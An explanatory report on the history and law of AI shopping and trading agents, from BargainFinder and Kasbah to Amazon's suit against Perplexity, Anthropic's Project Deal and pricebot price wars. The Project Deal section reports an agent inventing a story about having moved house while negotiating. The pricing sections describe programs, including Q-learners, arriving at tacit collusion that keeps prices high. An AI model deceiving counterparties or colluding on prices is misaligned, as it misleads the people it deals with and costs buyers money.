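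The injunction was a serious setback for the idea that any agent could use a publicly accessible catalogue. But Bidder's Edge had been copying listings for its own database, so the injunction didn't settle whether a shop could bar an agent that visited only because a particular customer had told it to. In 2003 the Supreme Court of California weakened the trespass argument in *Intel v. Hamidi* by requiring evidence of damage to a computer or its functioning.

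### Amazon sues Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional language-model agent, the Assistant. A customer can sign in to Amazon and ask the Assistant to find and buy a product. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It argued that the Assistant was entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, which violated Amazon's terms of service.

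Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a service that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed Facebook to shut the service out even though users had voluntarily given it their passwords. Further access was unauthorized once Facebook told the company to stop.

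On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is in progress. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access and that permission from Amazon's customers did not change this. About a week later the appeals court temporarily suspended the order. Perplexity's main defense at that stage was that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

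The appeals court accepted that argument. On 4 August it lifted the injunction and sent the case back to the district court. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, but the court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### Who "accesses" a shop?

The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The three judges first decided that "whoever" means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That left Perplexity and the customer as the two who could count as "whoever".

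The judges then looked at what it means to access a computer. Following an earlier decision of the US Supreme Court, they took it to mean entering the system. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how they applied this to Comet:

1. The customer's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
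3. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The browser on the customer's computer carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the judges concluded that the customer is the one who enters Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The same law also carries criminal penalties, and the judges worried that Amazon's theory might expose ordinary customers to them for using an agent.

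The ruling therefore depends on the same technical choice that made Jango hard to block.

| Program | Computer that contacted the shop | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BargainFinder, 1995 | Andersen's server | A third of the nine music shops blocked it |
| Jango, first version, 1997 | The customer's | Its requests looked like a customer's own |
| Bidder's Edge, 1999 | Servers that the company used | eBay blocked it and then won an injunction |
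| Comet, 2025 | The customer's | Amazon won an injunction, then lost it on appeal |

This is a strange way to decide who is responsible for a purchase. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, as some other companies do with their agents, the model could choose and buy the same product with the same effect on Amazon, but the ruling might no longer protect Perplexity. Cooley warns that agents which don't use the customer's computer as a relay carry a greater legal risk. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to route agents through the customer's computer, where shops find it hardest to tell an agent from a customer.

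Amazon objected that the Assistant does far more than a browser, and pointed out that Perplexity itself had compared it to an efficient human shopper. Perplexity preferred to compare it to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details. The judges did not choose between these comparisons, and said they were not creating general rules for AI agents.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision as a better precedent than the one it replaced, but thought Perplexity might still lose on other grounds. The judges had left open claims based on contracts or on civil wrongs such as trespass. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalled that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers, although he understood that the brokers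 operated it themselves. Goldman also asked how the ruling affects Perplexity's users. According to a footnote in the opinion, Amazon can still regulate them through its terms of service, so a customer who sends an agent to the shop might be breaking a contract.

### Amazon blocks Meta's agent

Amazon turned to contract law soon after the court refused to rehear the appeal. On 21 September 2026 it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with claims that were contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling applied only to the evidence then before the court, so new evidence about how Comet works could lead to a different result.

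The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI next.

Amazon's reasons include security. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports Amazon's claims that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalized features of its pages, an objection close to the one music shops made in 1995. Perplexity has accused Amazon of bombarding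 customers with advertising, and an agent that goes straight to a product makes those advertisements less valuable.

Amazon argues that a shopping agent should respect a shop's decision not to take part, just as a food-ordering app has to respect a restaurant's. This is a reasonable argument for agents to identify themselves. But once they do, a shop can refuse every agent except its own, and Amazon has one. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that Amazon's assistant brought in $12 billion of additional sales in 2025, or 2% of the company's business. That assistant has no obvious reason to send customers to cheaper rivals, which was BargainFinder's purpose.

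### Asking for advice and letting an agent buy

By late 2026 many people were using AI to decide what to buy, but few let it place the order. Figures for the first use can easily make the second look more common than it is. In a survey that Wahba cites, 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, which can be as simple as asking for gift ideas and then buying one in a shop.

Other companies have been more welcoming than Amazon. Walmart partnered with Google to help people find and buy its products through Gemini, and Target's customers can ask for ideas in ChatGPT and pay for the products in a single checkout. But buying through a chatbot has had a difficult start. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced a way to buy from some shops without leaving ChatGPT, but later retreated from it. In November 2026, it announced Wallet, which lets agents pay within limits the customer sets.

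Visa tested 22 personal AI agents in the fall of 2026 by asking them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, or 330 in all. Of these, 57% ended well, but that includes trips on which the agent only suggested a suitable product, so the share that ended in a suitable purchase may be considerably lower. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. The agents presumably varied widely in quality, so the average does not show how well the best one performs.

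These mistakes differ from those of the 1990s. ShopBot had trouble finding the price on a page, but its user had already chosen the product. Visa's agents had to choose the product based on a description of someone's needs, which is harder and closer to what people had hoped agents would do. In the Perplexity case, Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price. The judges considered this weak evidence of harm, but Visa's results suggest that the worry was reasonable.

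Traffic from AI assistants is growing quickly from a low base. The market research firm Emarketer found that visits to US retail sites from AI services were almost five times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. In November, the consultancy Bain estimated from data by the analytics company Similarweb that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Such figures may miss some agents that work in the customer's own browser, because their visits look like the customer's. They are also a poor guide to how many orders AI assistants place, since a person who follows a chatbot's link may complete the purchase unaided.

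*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that AI agents placed about one in 6,150 orders (about 0.016%) on Black Friday 2026, while more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy. The agents' share depends heavily on which shops' orders are counted and how agents' orders are recognized, so it is not a sound basis for judging online shopping as a whole. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, gave less precise evidence in the same direction when he told analysts in November that agentic shopping accounted for only a small amount of sales.

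### Did the forecasts ignore the shops?

The forecast that a program could compare prices across shops *held*, at least for products with a standard name, such as CDs and software. People did come to use such comparisons routinely, as forecast, but by *another route*, mostly through websites that the shops supplied with data and often paid. The forecasts that buyers' agents would search every shop and that people would commonly leave the purchase to an agent were both *wrong* as of December 2026. The second failed because of low adoption rather than a lack of basic capability, since Jango could start an order in 1997.

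White's story left out any conflict with the shops, but Crowston had a model of which sellers would resist, and Guttman and colleagues described the blocking clearly. Their mistake was to treat it mainly as a technical problem that a better-disguised agent could solve. They did not foresee that shops could go to court, or that a comparison service might make more money by working with the shops than by getting around them.

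Resistance from shops only partly explains why so few people let agents buy for them. Target and Walmart want agents to bring them customers, but Target still gets only a small amount of its sales this way. If blocking were the main obstacle, agents should be doing much better at the shops that welcome them. The errors in Visa's test and people's reluctance to trust a program with their money are probably also part of the reason.

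## Marketplaces where agents trade: Kasbah in 1996 and Project Deal in 2025

In 1996 Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes built Kasbah, a website where private buyers and sellers could each create a program to haggle for them. A shop may lose by admitting agents that compare its prices, but students trading a used textbook have no such reason to keep agents out. All of Kasbah's agents ran inside one program on one computer at MIT's Media Laboratory, so they did not have to travel between computers, and no shop could block them.

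### How a Kasbah agent haggled

The owner of a Kasbah agent gave it a good to buy or sell, a starting price, a limit, a deadline and one of three strategies. A selling agent lowered its price from the starting price until it reached the limit at the deadline, and a buying agent raised its price in the same way. According to Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, an "anxious" agent changed its price at a steady rate, a "greedy" one (or "frugal", if it was buying) changed its price little until late, and a "cool-headed" one was in between.

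Smith (1998), in *Kasbah@MIT*, a thesis on a later version, gives the equation. For a seller it amounts to:

p(t) = start − (start − limit) × (t/T)^k

Here t is the time since the agent began, T is the time from its start to the deadline, and k is 1 for an anxious agent, 2 for a cool-headed one and 3 for a greedy one. Suppose a seller starts at 60 and will not go below 30. Halfway to the deadline, the anxious agent asks 45, the cool-headed one 52.50 and the greedy one 56.25.

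To see what patience is worth, suppose also that the market is open from 11 am to 5 pm and has only one buying agent, an anxious one that starts at 20 and will go up to 50. The two agents make a deal when their prices meet.

| Seller's strategy | Asking price at 2 pm | Time of the deal | Price of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious (k = 1) | 45 | 3:00 pm | 40 |
| Cool-headed (k = 2) | 52.50 | about 3:33 pm | about 42.75 |
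| Greedy (k = 3) | 56.25 | about 3:51 pm | about 44.20 |

The greedy seller earns about 4 more than the anxious one, but risks losing the buyer to a rival during the extra 51 minutes. The agent could not adjust for that risk, because its price depended only on elapsed time, however many competitors it had.

Agents exchanged only two kinds of message: requests for another agent's current price, and binding offers that the recipient could accept or refuse. The marketplace showed each seller's agent which buyer's agent was offering the most, and gave every agent a turn before any agent had a second one. Since the MIT group had written all the agents, it did not need KQML or any other agent communication language.

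### Six hours of trading for mugs and watches

On 30 October 1996 the laboratory tested a simplified Kasbah with 171 industry guests at a symposium. Each guest received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. There were nine kinds of goods, including mugs, cameras, watches and boxes of chocolates. Guests could buy a bottle of wine for 70 bits at the end of the day, which gave them a reason to care about the money. They set up their agents at 20 kiosks and got a pager message when an agent had made a deal.

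By 5 pm, 510 of the market's 625 agents had made deals. Each deal involves two agents, so there were about 255 sales. This total probably makes the market look slightly more successful than it was, because the organisers added their own agents shortly before closing to distribute leftover goods.

The strategies affected prices as expected. Anxious agents paid about 45 for a mug on average, and frugal ones about 25. Their effect on the chance of a deal is less clear. When buying mugs, 90% of anxious agents succeeded, compared with 65% of frugal ones, but for most other goods the frugal agents had the highest success rate. Chavez and colleagues suggest that this was because users kept intervening. The average user changed or deleted agents 6.5 times, or almost twice for each agent created, so a frugal agent may have succeeded because its owner raised its price by hand.

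Some guests skipped talks to stand at the kiosks and follow everything their agents did. They evidently enjoyed the market, but an agent that needs so much watching does not save its owner any time.

Many guests also bought more than they could pay for. Each agent had a spending limit that did not account for its owner's balance, so three agents with limits of 40 could spend 120 for somebody who had 50. In Telescript, related agents had to share an allowance of computing time, but Kasbah had no shared budget for money. The designers had considered linking agents so that one purchase would stop the others, but decided against it because they thought it would take too long to explain to the guests.

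Moukas, Guttman and Maes recount in *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce* that around 12:30 pm somebody spread a false rumour that everyone would receive a free watch at the end of the day. People rushed to change the prices of their watch-buying agents, and the price of watches plummeted. It recovered once the guests learned the rumour was false.

### Was trust the real limit?

Chavez and colleagues concluded that users' trust, more than AI technology, limited how sophisticated trading agents could be. They had simplified Kasbah after early tests in which people seemed uncomfortable letting a program make purchases for them when its behaviour was complex and hard to predict.

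An earlier pilot gives some support to this view. *Kasbah* (Chavez, 1997) describes how about ten students and a faculty member used agents to trade playing cards, each trying to assemble the best poker hand. Many were disappointed that the agents were so simple. But when Chavez asked what would improve the agents, most wanted more information about the market so they could choose better settings themselves, and hardly anybody asked for more complex behaviour.

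This is thin evidence for a general conclusion. The players were agent researchers, and the group published no comparison of people's trust in simple and sophisticated agents. The symposium also did not test one of the main weaknesses of 1990s AI. There were only nine kinds of goods, all chosen from a list, so no agent had to work out what anybody was selling.

Chavez and colleagues were fairly cautious about the consequences of agent marketplaces. They thought one could argue that such markets would come closer to economists' ideal of an efficient market. They hoped people would trade more second-hand goods, because agents would make it easier to find a buyer for something few people want. They called the fate of brokers an open question, since agents would automate the work of bringing buyers and sellers together.

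Moukas and colleagues were bolder in 1998, writing that prices no longer had to be fixed because a selling agent could tailor its offer to each customer. Without giving a date, they expected such opportunities and lower transaction costs to "revolutionize electronic commerce", and hoped that agents might get better prices than their owners could.

### Used books and real money

The group planned a longer trial for all of MIT, with up to 10,000 users, and hoped to start it in early 1997. The version Smith describes opened on 3 February 1998, and 719 people joined. They traded their own books and music for real money and could rate one another after a deal.

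Sellers described an item by filling in a form with fields such as title, author and condition. The system treated two titles as the same if about two-thirds of the text matched. This allowed for spelling mistakes, but Smith warned that a computer could also confuse "physics" with "psychics". Agents therefore had to ask their owners before making a deal, which they had not done at the symposium. This loss of independence was due more to the limits of AI than to any lack of trust.

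People created many agents but completed so few transactions that Smith called the experiment "quantitatively inconclusive". He compared the site to classified advertisements, most of which never lead to a sale. A student selling an unusual book needs a buyer at MIT, and without one the agent's bargaining strategy is useless. The system was also slow. With several hundred agents taking turns, a deal between two of them could take several minutes.

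### Project Deal

Language models made it much easier for agents to deal in unusual goods. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025 among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had a budget of $100, and participants later received that sum as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

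The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A program picked agents at random, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They negotiated in ordinary English, without price curves or a fixed sequence of messages. Once trading began, the employees could not intervene or approve deals. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

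In one negotiation, the seller's agent suggested about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bicycle. The buyer's agent pointed out that it needed repairs and offered $55, and they settled on $65. A Kasbah agent could have reached the same price, but it could not have given the condition of the tires as a reason. The buyer's agent also bargained in the style of a cowboy down on his luck, as its owner had asked.

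Some results show how little the agents knew about their owners. One bought a man the same snowboard he already had. Another was arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog when it made up a story about having just moved house. Anthropic says it does not recommend running agents in the real world without human approval.

### A stronger and a weaker negotiator

Anthropic secretly ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that led to real exchanges, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

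People with Opus made about two more deals in these mixed runs. Using all four runs, Anthropic estimated that the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was selling it and $2.45 less when Opus was buying. The median price was only $12. Participants averaged five or six deals per run, so Haiku's weaker bargaining would have cost its user very roughly $14, in addition to the missed deals. In an extreme case, the same buyer paid $65 for the folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

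These estimates are more reliable than a simple comparison of average prices. Deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents, but the two groups involved different goods. Even the smaller estimates may be somewhat too high, because agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable benefit. Sellers who did this received about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who did this did not pay less.

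Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning even-handed. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result.

Anthropic takes this to mean that people with weaker agents may not realize they are worse off. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. With only 28 people, the true share who would prefer the Opus result could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. Participants were also ranking whole sets of purchases and sales, so someone might prefer the Haiku run because it included a book they wanted. The worry is still reasonable, because participants could look at all four results, whereas in a real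 market the owner of the bicycle would see only the $38.

The comparison covers two models from one company, which sells both and charges more for Opus. Other researchers would need to repeat it with different models before anyone could say how much a better agent is worth.

### Comparing the trials

| | Kasbah, 1996 | Kasbah@MIT, 1998 | Project Deal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 171 symposium guests | 719 registered users | 69 Anthropic employees |
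| Duration | Six hours | Several months | One week |
| Goods | Nine kinds, with many copies | Users' own books and music | Employees' own belongings, and some outings |
| Money | 50 units of play money each | The users' own | $100 each from the company |
| How agents bargained | Three price curves | Three price curves | Free conversation in English |
| Owner's role during trading | Could change or delete agents | Could change agents and had to approve deals | None |
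| Sales | About 255 | Few | 186 |

The biggest technical advance is in the kind of goods agents can trade. The symposium's agents could trade easily because many people owned the same mug. In Project Deal, most items were one of a kind, and an agent had to judge from a short interview whether its owner might want somebody's old bicycle or painting, which Kasbah's agents could not do.

Project Deal also weakens the claim that people will accept only agents whose behaviour they can easily understand. Nobody can fully predict how a language model will negotiate, yet the participants let it trade without supervision, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the model, they were mostly trading cheap things with colleagues, and those who said they would pay might not actually do so.

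In both 1996 and 2025, the organisers gave people something to spend, put them in the same building and helped them exchange the goods. The MIT trial of 1998 was the only one in which people spent their own money, and it produced very little trade. Language models probably explain part of the difference between that trial and Project Deal, since they are much better at matching buyers with unusual goods, but the free $100 may explain some of it too. A trial that gave language-model agents to ordinary people without a subsidy would help to separate the two effects. It would also have to allow for dishonest traders, which Project Deal did not. Microsoft had included manipulative sellers in Magentic Marketplace, but that was a simulation.

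### Why eBay moved to fixed prices

Between the MIT trials and Project Deal, online trade among individuals grew very large without negotiating agents. eBay, which opened as an auction site in 1995, had about 180 million active buyers by 2019.

eBay did use a very simple kind of agent. With proxy bidding, a buyer enters a maximum, and the site raises the bid only as far as necessary to stay ahead of others. If one person's maximum is $50 and the next highest is $42, the first person wins for slightly more than $42. The buyer does not have to choose a strategy, because the runner-up determines the price. A Kasbah buyer, by contrast, had to guess how long to hold out.

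Many people expected this kind of pricing to spread. In 2000 The Economist suggested that the internet might create a lasting global market where "no prices are ever fixed for long", as quoted in *Auctions versus Posted Prices in Online Markets* (Einav, Farronato and colleagues, 2016). But eBay moved toward fixed prices. It began to allow fixed-price listings in 2002, and their share of sales by value, compared with auctions, rose from 21.1% in 2005 to 51.6% in 2009. By early 2019 the share was 89%, including sales on eBay's ticket site StubHub (eBay, 2019).

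Einav and colleagues found that only a small part of the shift came from professional sellers of new products replacing people selling their old belongings. Of the 30.5-point rise between 2005 and 2009, 25.7 points came from changes within the same groups of sellers and categories of goods.

They also looked at cases where one seller had offered the same item both by auction and at a fixed price. On average, auctions brought 4.7% less than fixed prices in 2003 and 16.5% less by 2009, though they were still more likely to end in a sale. Competition from other shops explains part of the change, especially for electronics and computers. For goods such as clothing and collectibles, buyers' declining interest in auctions mattered more. Bidding may have become less fun once there were other ways to pass the time online, and a typical auction lasted a week.

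This helps explain why Kasbah's method did not spread. Proxy bidding had already spared people the work of watching an auction, yet many still preferred to pay a known price at once. Kasbah's agents would not have suited these buyers, because the agents got better prices by waiting. A language-model agent can finish haggling in a few messages, so delay is no longer much of an obstacle. But there is often little to haggle over when a buyer can look up the price of a new product in many shops.

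Some bargaining survived on eBay. Sellers can send a lower offer to an interested buyer, and eBay reported that such offers brought in more than $1 billion of sales in 2020. That was only about 1% of the site's trade. Outside agents can't easily revive the practice there. eBay's terms forbid AI agents from placing orders without human review, and by November 2026 it had begun to block some of them from even browsing, Apetrei (2026) reported in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*.

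### Markets where programs do trade

Programs now trade with one another constantly in advertising. When someone opens a web page, an exchange can send many advertisers' bidding programs a description of the empty advertising space and often data about the visitor. Each program has roughly a tenth of a second to reply with a price. The exchange picks a winner, whose advertisement appears as the page loads. Search engines had sold advertisements through automated auctions since the late 1990s, and these faster auctions spread from about 2009. By the early 2020s, the research firm Emarketer estimated that automated systems handled around nine-tenths of US spending on display advertising, although this includes deals at prices agreed in advance.

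Share trading is closer to Kasbah's design. Economists call both a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can join or leave at any time and a sale takes place whenever a bid reaches an asking price. In 2001, researchers at IBM had people and programs trade in the same laboratory market, and the programs made larger gains than the people. By 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission was citing estimates that high-frequency traders, whose programs can place and cancel orders within a fraction of a second, accounted for half or more of the volume in US shares.

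Accidents like those of 1996 happened in these markets too, with much larger sums. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes, and many traders blamed programs that react to headlines. The watch rumour had affected prices more slowly, because people had to walk to a kiosk to change them. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital made unintended trades that lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Kasbah's guests had overspent for a similar reason, since nothing compared their agents' total commitments with what they could afford.

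Several features made these markets suitable for simple programs. One share in a company is the same as another, and advertising exchanges describe each space in a standard format, so a program does not have to interpret a seller's description. The exchange also arranges the payment, and buyers and sellers do not have to meet to hand over goods. A firm that makes millions of trades can pay its programmers from a tiny gain on each, while someone selling one textbook might gain only a few dollars in total.

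The claim that programs could negotiate sales for people *held*, since Kasbah did it in 1996, though only for goods that were easy to describe. Nwana's forecast of "some restricted buying and selling on our behalf" within three to five years also *held* if proxy bidding counts, which his modest wording allows.

The forecast of agent marketplaces for consumers was *wrong* as of December 2026, though it could still turn out to be *late*. One week of trading among Anthropic's employees shows that such a market is feasible, but people do not ordinarily buy and sell this way.

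In advertising and securities, trading between programs became normal within about fifteen years of Kasbah. The MIT researchers deserve only limited credit for this, because they were mainly writing about consumer goods, and Wall Street had used programs to place orders since the 1980s. Second-hand trade did grow, as they had hoped, but through sites with searchable listings, photographs and ratings rather than through agents. Nwana's suggestion that agents might make brokers redundant was wrong for second-hand trade, where eBay became a very large broker that charges sellers a fee.

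## Price wars between pricing programs

By the late 1990s, researchers at IBM expected sellers to let software change their posted prices, even between one customer and the next. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, used the word "pricebot" for a program that automatically adjusts a seller's prices in response to rivals and demand. They gave the example of Books.com, which already had such a program. When a customer asked for a book, it looked up the price at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders, and offered slightly less than the lowest.

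Kephart and colleagues predicted that shopping agents would lead sellers to adopt pricing programs. In their example, checking three online bookshops for a Harry Potter novel took about five minutes and saved a penny. A shopping agent called DealPilot listed about 50 offers in 20 seconds, and the cheapest was half a dollar below the best of those three. They argued that buyers with such tools would force sellers to respond quickly to each other's prices, which people could not do by hand for millions of products. In IBM's simulations, pricing programs often undercut one another until prices were very low, jumped back to a high price, and started again. Kephart and colleagues expected billions of trading agents on the internet within a decade.

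### Three pricing rules

Greenwald and Kephart (1999), in *Shopbots and Pricebots*, simulated a market for one standard product with 1,000 buyers and five sellers. The product cost each seller 0.50, and no buyer would pay more than 1.00. A quarter of the buyers picked a seller at random, and the rest used a shopping agent to buy from the cheapest seller. If the sellers had colluded to charge 1.00, each would have made an average profit of 0.10 for every purchase in the market.

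| Pricing rule | How the program sets its price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic | Draws a random price from a distribution calculated on the assumption that rivals do the same | 0.0255 |
| Undercutting ("myoptimal") | Chooses the price that earns the most right now, given the rivals' current prices | 0.0515 |
| Trial and error ("derivative-following") | Keeps moving the price in one direction until profit falls, then reverses | 0.0841 |

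The programs that had the least information earned the highest profits. When a trial-and-error program cuts its price but fails to undercut its cheapest rival, it loses profit, so it starts raising its price again. The rival can then raise its price too. Price declines therefore ended easily, while price rises were faster and more reliable. Greenwald and Kephart called the result tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without any agreement, and remarked that there was "nothing illegal about their collusive behavior".

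This arrangement was unstable. In the 2000 article, which used a different mix of buyers, five trial-and-error sellers earned 0.0387 each. If one switched to undercutting, its profit rose to 0.0690 and the profits of the other four fell to about 0.0225 each. Each seller therefore had a reason to switch, but once all five had switched, they earned only 0.0337 each.

### A price war between two shops

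A market with two shops and 100 buyers shows why undercutting produces a cycle. The product again costs the shops 0.50, and the maximum price is 1.00. Half the buyers compare prices and choose the cheaper shop, and the others split evenly between the two, so the cheaper shop gets 75 customers and the more expensive one gets 25.

Suppose a rival charges 0.80. A shop would earn 75 × 0.29 = 21.75 by charging 0.79 but only 25 × 0.50 = 12.50 by charging 1.00, so it undercuts. The rival does the same, and the price falls a cent at a time. When the rival reaches 0.68, charging 0.67 still earns the shop 12.75. But when the rival reaches 0.67, charging 0.66 would earn only 12.00, less than the 12.50 available at 1.00, so the shop gives up the buyers who compare prices and returns to 1.00. The rival can then raise its price to 0.99 and still be cheaper, and the undercutting starts again.

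The turning point is the price p at which the two options earn the same. If c is the cost, v the maximum price and s the share of buyers who compare, the cheaper shop gets a share (1 + s)/2 of the buyers and the dearer one (1 − s)/2. Setting (p − c)(1 + s)/2 equal to (v − c)(1 − s)/2 gives:

p − c = (v − c)(1 − s)/(1 + s)

With s = 0.5, this is 0.50 × 0.5/1.5, or about 0.17 above cost. The last column below shows the average price at the cheaper shop if the price falls at a steady rate from 1.00 to the turning point.

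| Share of buyers who compare | Turning point | Average price during the war |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.76 |

Even when nine in ten buyers compare prices, the average price stays about halfway between the sellers' cost and the maximum. Buyers save much less from such a price war than the name suggests, because prices stay well above cost for most of each cycle.

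### Sellers that look ahead

An undercutting program sets its price as if its rivals' prices will not change. *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in an economy of software agents* (1998), another paper from IBM's project, reported that programs could greatly reduce or end price wars by anticipating their rivals' likely responses even a very short way ahead.

Kephart and colleagues also let programs learn this foresight using Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of its own price and its rival's. Each entry is an estimate of the profit that will follow, with later profits counting for less. The program updates the entries from experience and picks the price with the highest estimated profit.

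The test market had two sellers and no production cost, and a cartel would have earned most by charging 0.50. Two undercutting programs earned 0.0892 each. A learner facing an undercutter would drop its price straight to 0.037 once the rival's price fell below about 0.20, which made the rival return to 0.50. This cut off the least profitable part of the price war, and both sellers earned more. When two learners competed, one ended each war so early that prices never fell below 0.44. They earned 0.1254 and 0.1171, together 97% of what a cartel could have made.

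The method did not extend easily to larger markets. With 100 possible prices, its table has 10,000 entries for two sellers and 10 billion for five. Kephart and colleagues saw learning as a promising cure for price wars and planned to make it practical for more sellers. They gave little attention to how much ending price wars would cost buyers.

### The $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon for well over a million dollars each. He worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching the page (Eisen 2011, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook repriced its copy at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

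Profnath evidently wanted to undercut bordeebook slightly. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed a margin because it planned to buy profnath's if anyone placed an order. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27% a day (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268). Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. From there, the same rules would take about 51 days to get back to the peak.

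IBM's researchers had warned of a related accident in which two shops' programs could query each other forever, because each shop sets a price only when a customer asks and looks up the other's price first. The book's sellers avoided this because they updated their prices on a schedule, but neither had set a maximum price.

### Pricing programs on Amazon

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, looked for pricing programs among ordinary sellers. They recorded prices for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over about four months in 2014 and 2015. Since they could not see the sellers' software, they searched for sellers who had changed a product's price at least 20 times and whose prices closely followed the lowest price, the second-lowest or Amazon's own. They found 543 such sellers, who made up 2.4% of all sellers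 in the data and 38% of those that changed prices that often.

Most of these sellers did not always try to offer the lowest price. About 82% of sales went through the "Buy Box", the part of the product page with the purchase button, and Amazon chooses which seller's offer appears there. Price was the most important factor in that choice, but customer feedback also counted, and sellers suspected of using pricing programs often won the box without the lowest price. One seller would go as low as $12 but charged up to 40% more most of the time. Prices also moved more on products with a suspected program. The Buy Box price never changed for 2% of these products, compared with 20% of the others. Chen and colleagues did not establish whether buyers paid more or less as a result.

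*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by the economist Leon Musolff, shows that sellers who began using repricing software lowered their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by nearly 10%. This is the price war that IBM expected. But the companies that sell the software had found a way to counter it, a "resetting" strategy that regularly raises a seller's price in the hope that rivals will follow, which they often did. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised rivals' prices and market prices by 11.4%. Some software lets sellers reset prices at night, when few customers are awake to notice the increase.

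The resulting cycle looks like IBM's, with many small cuts and an occasional large increase, but the increases happen for a different reason. IBM's undercutting programs raised their prices because a high price earned more at that moment, even if no rival followed. The sellers on Amazon gave up some sales so that their rivals would raise prices too. Musolff's model implies that prices could rise a lot if such strategies became common, but cycles were still relatively rare in his data.

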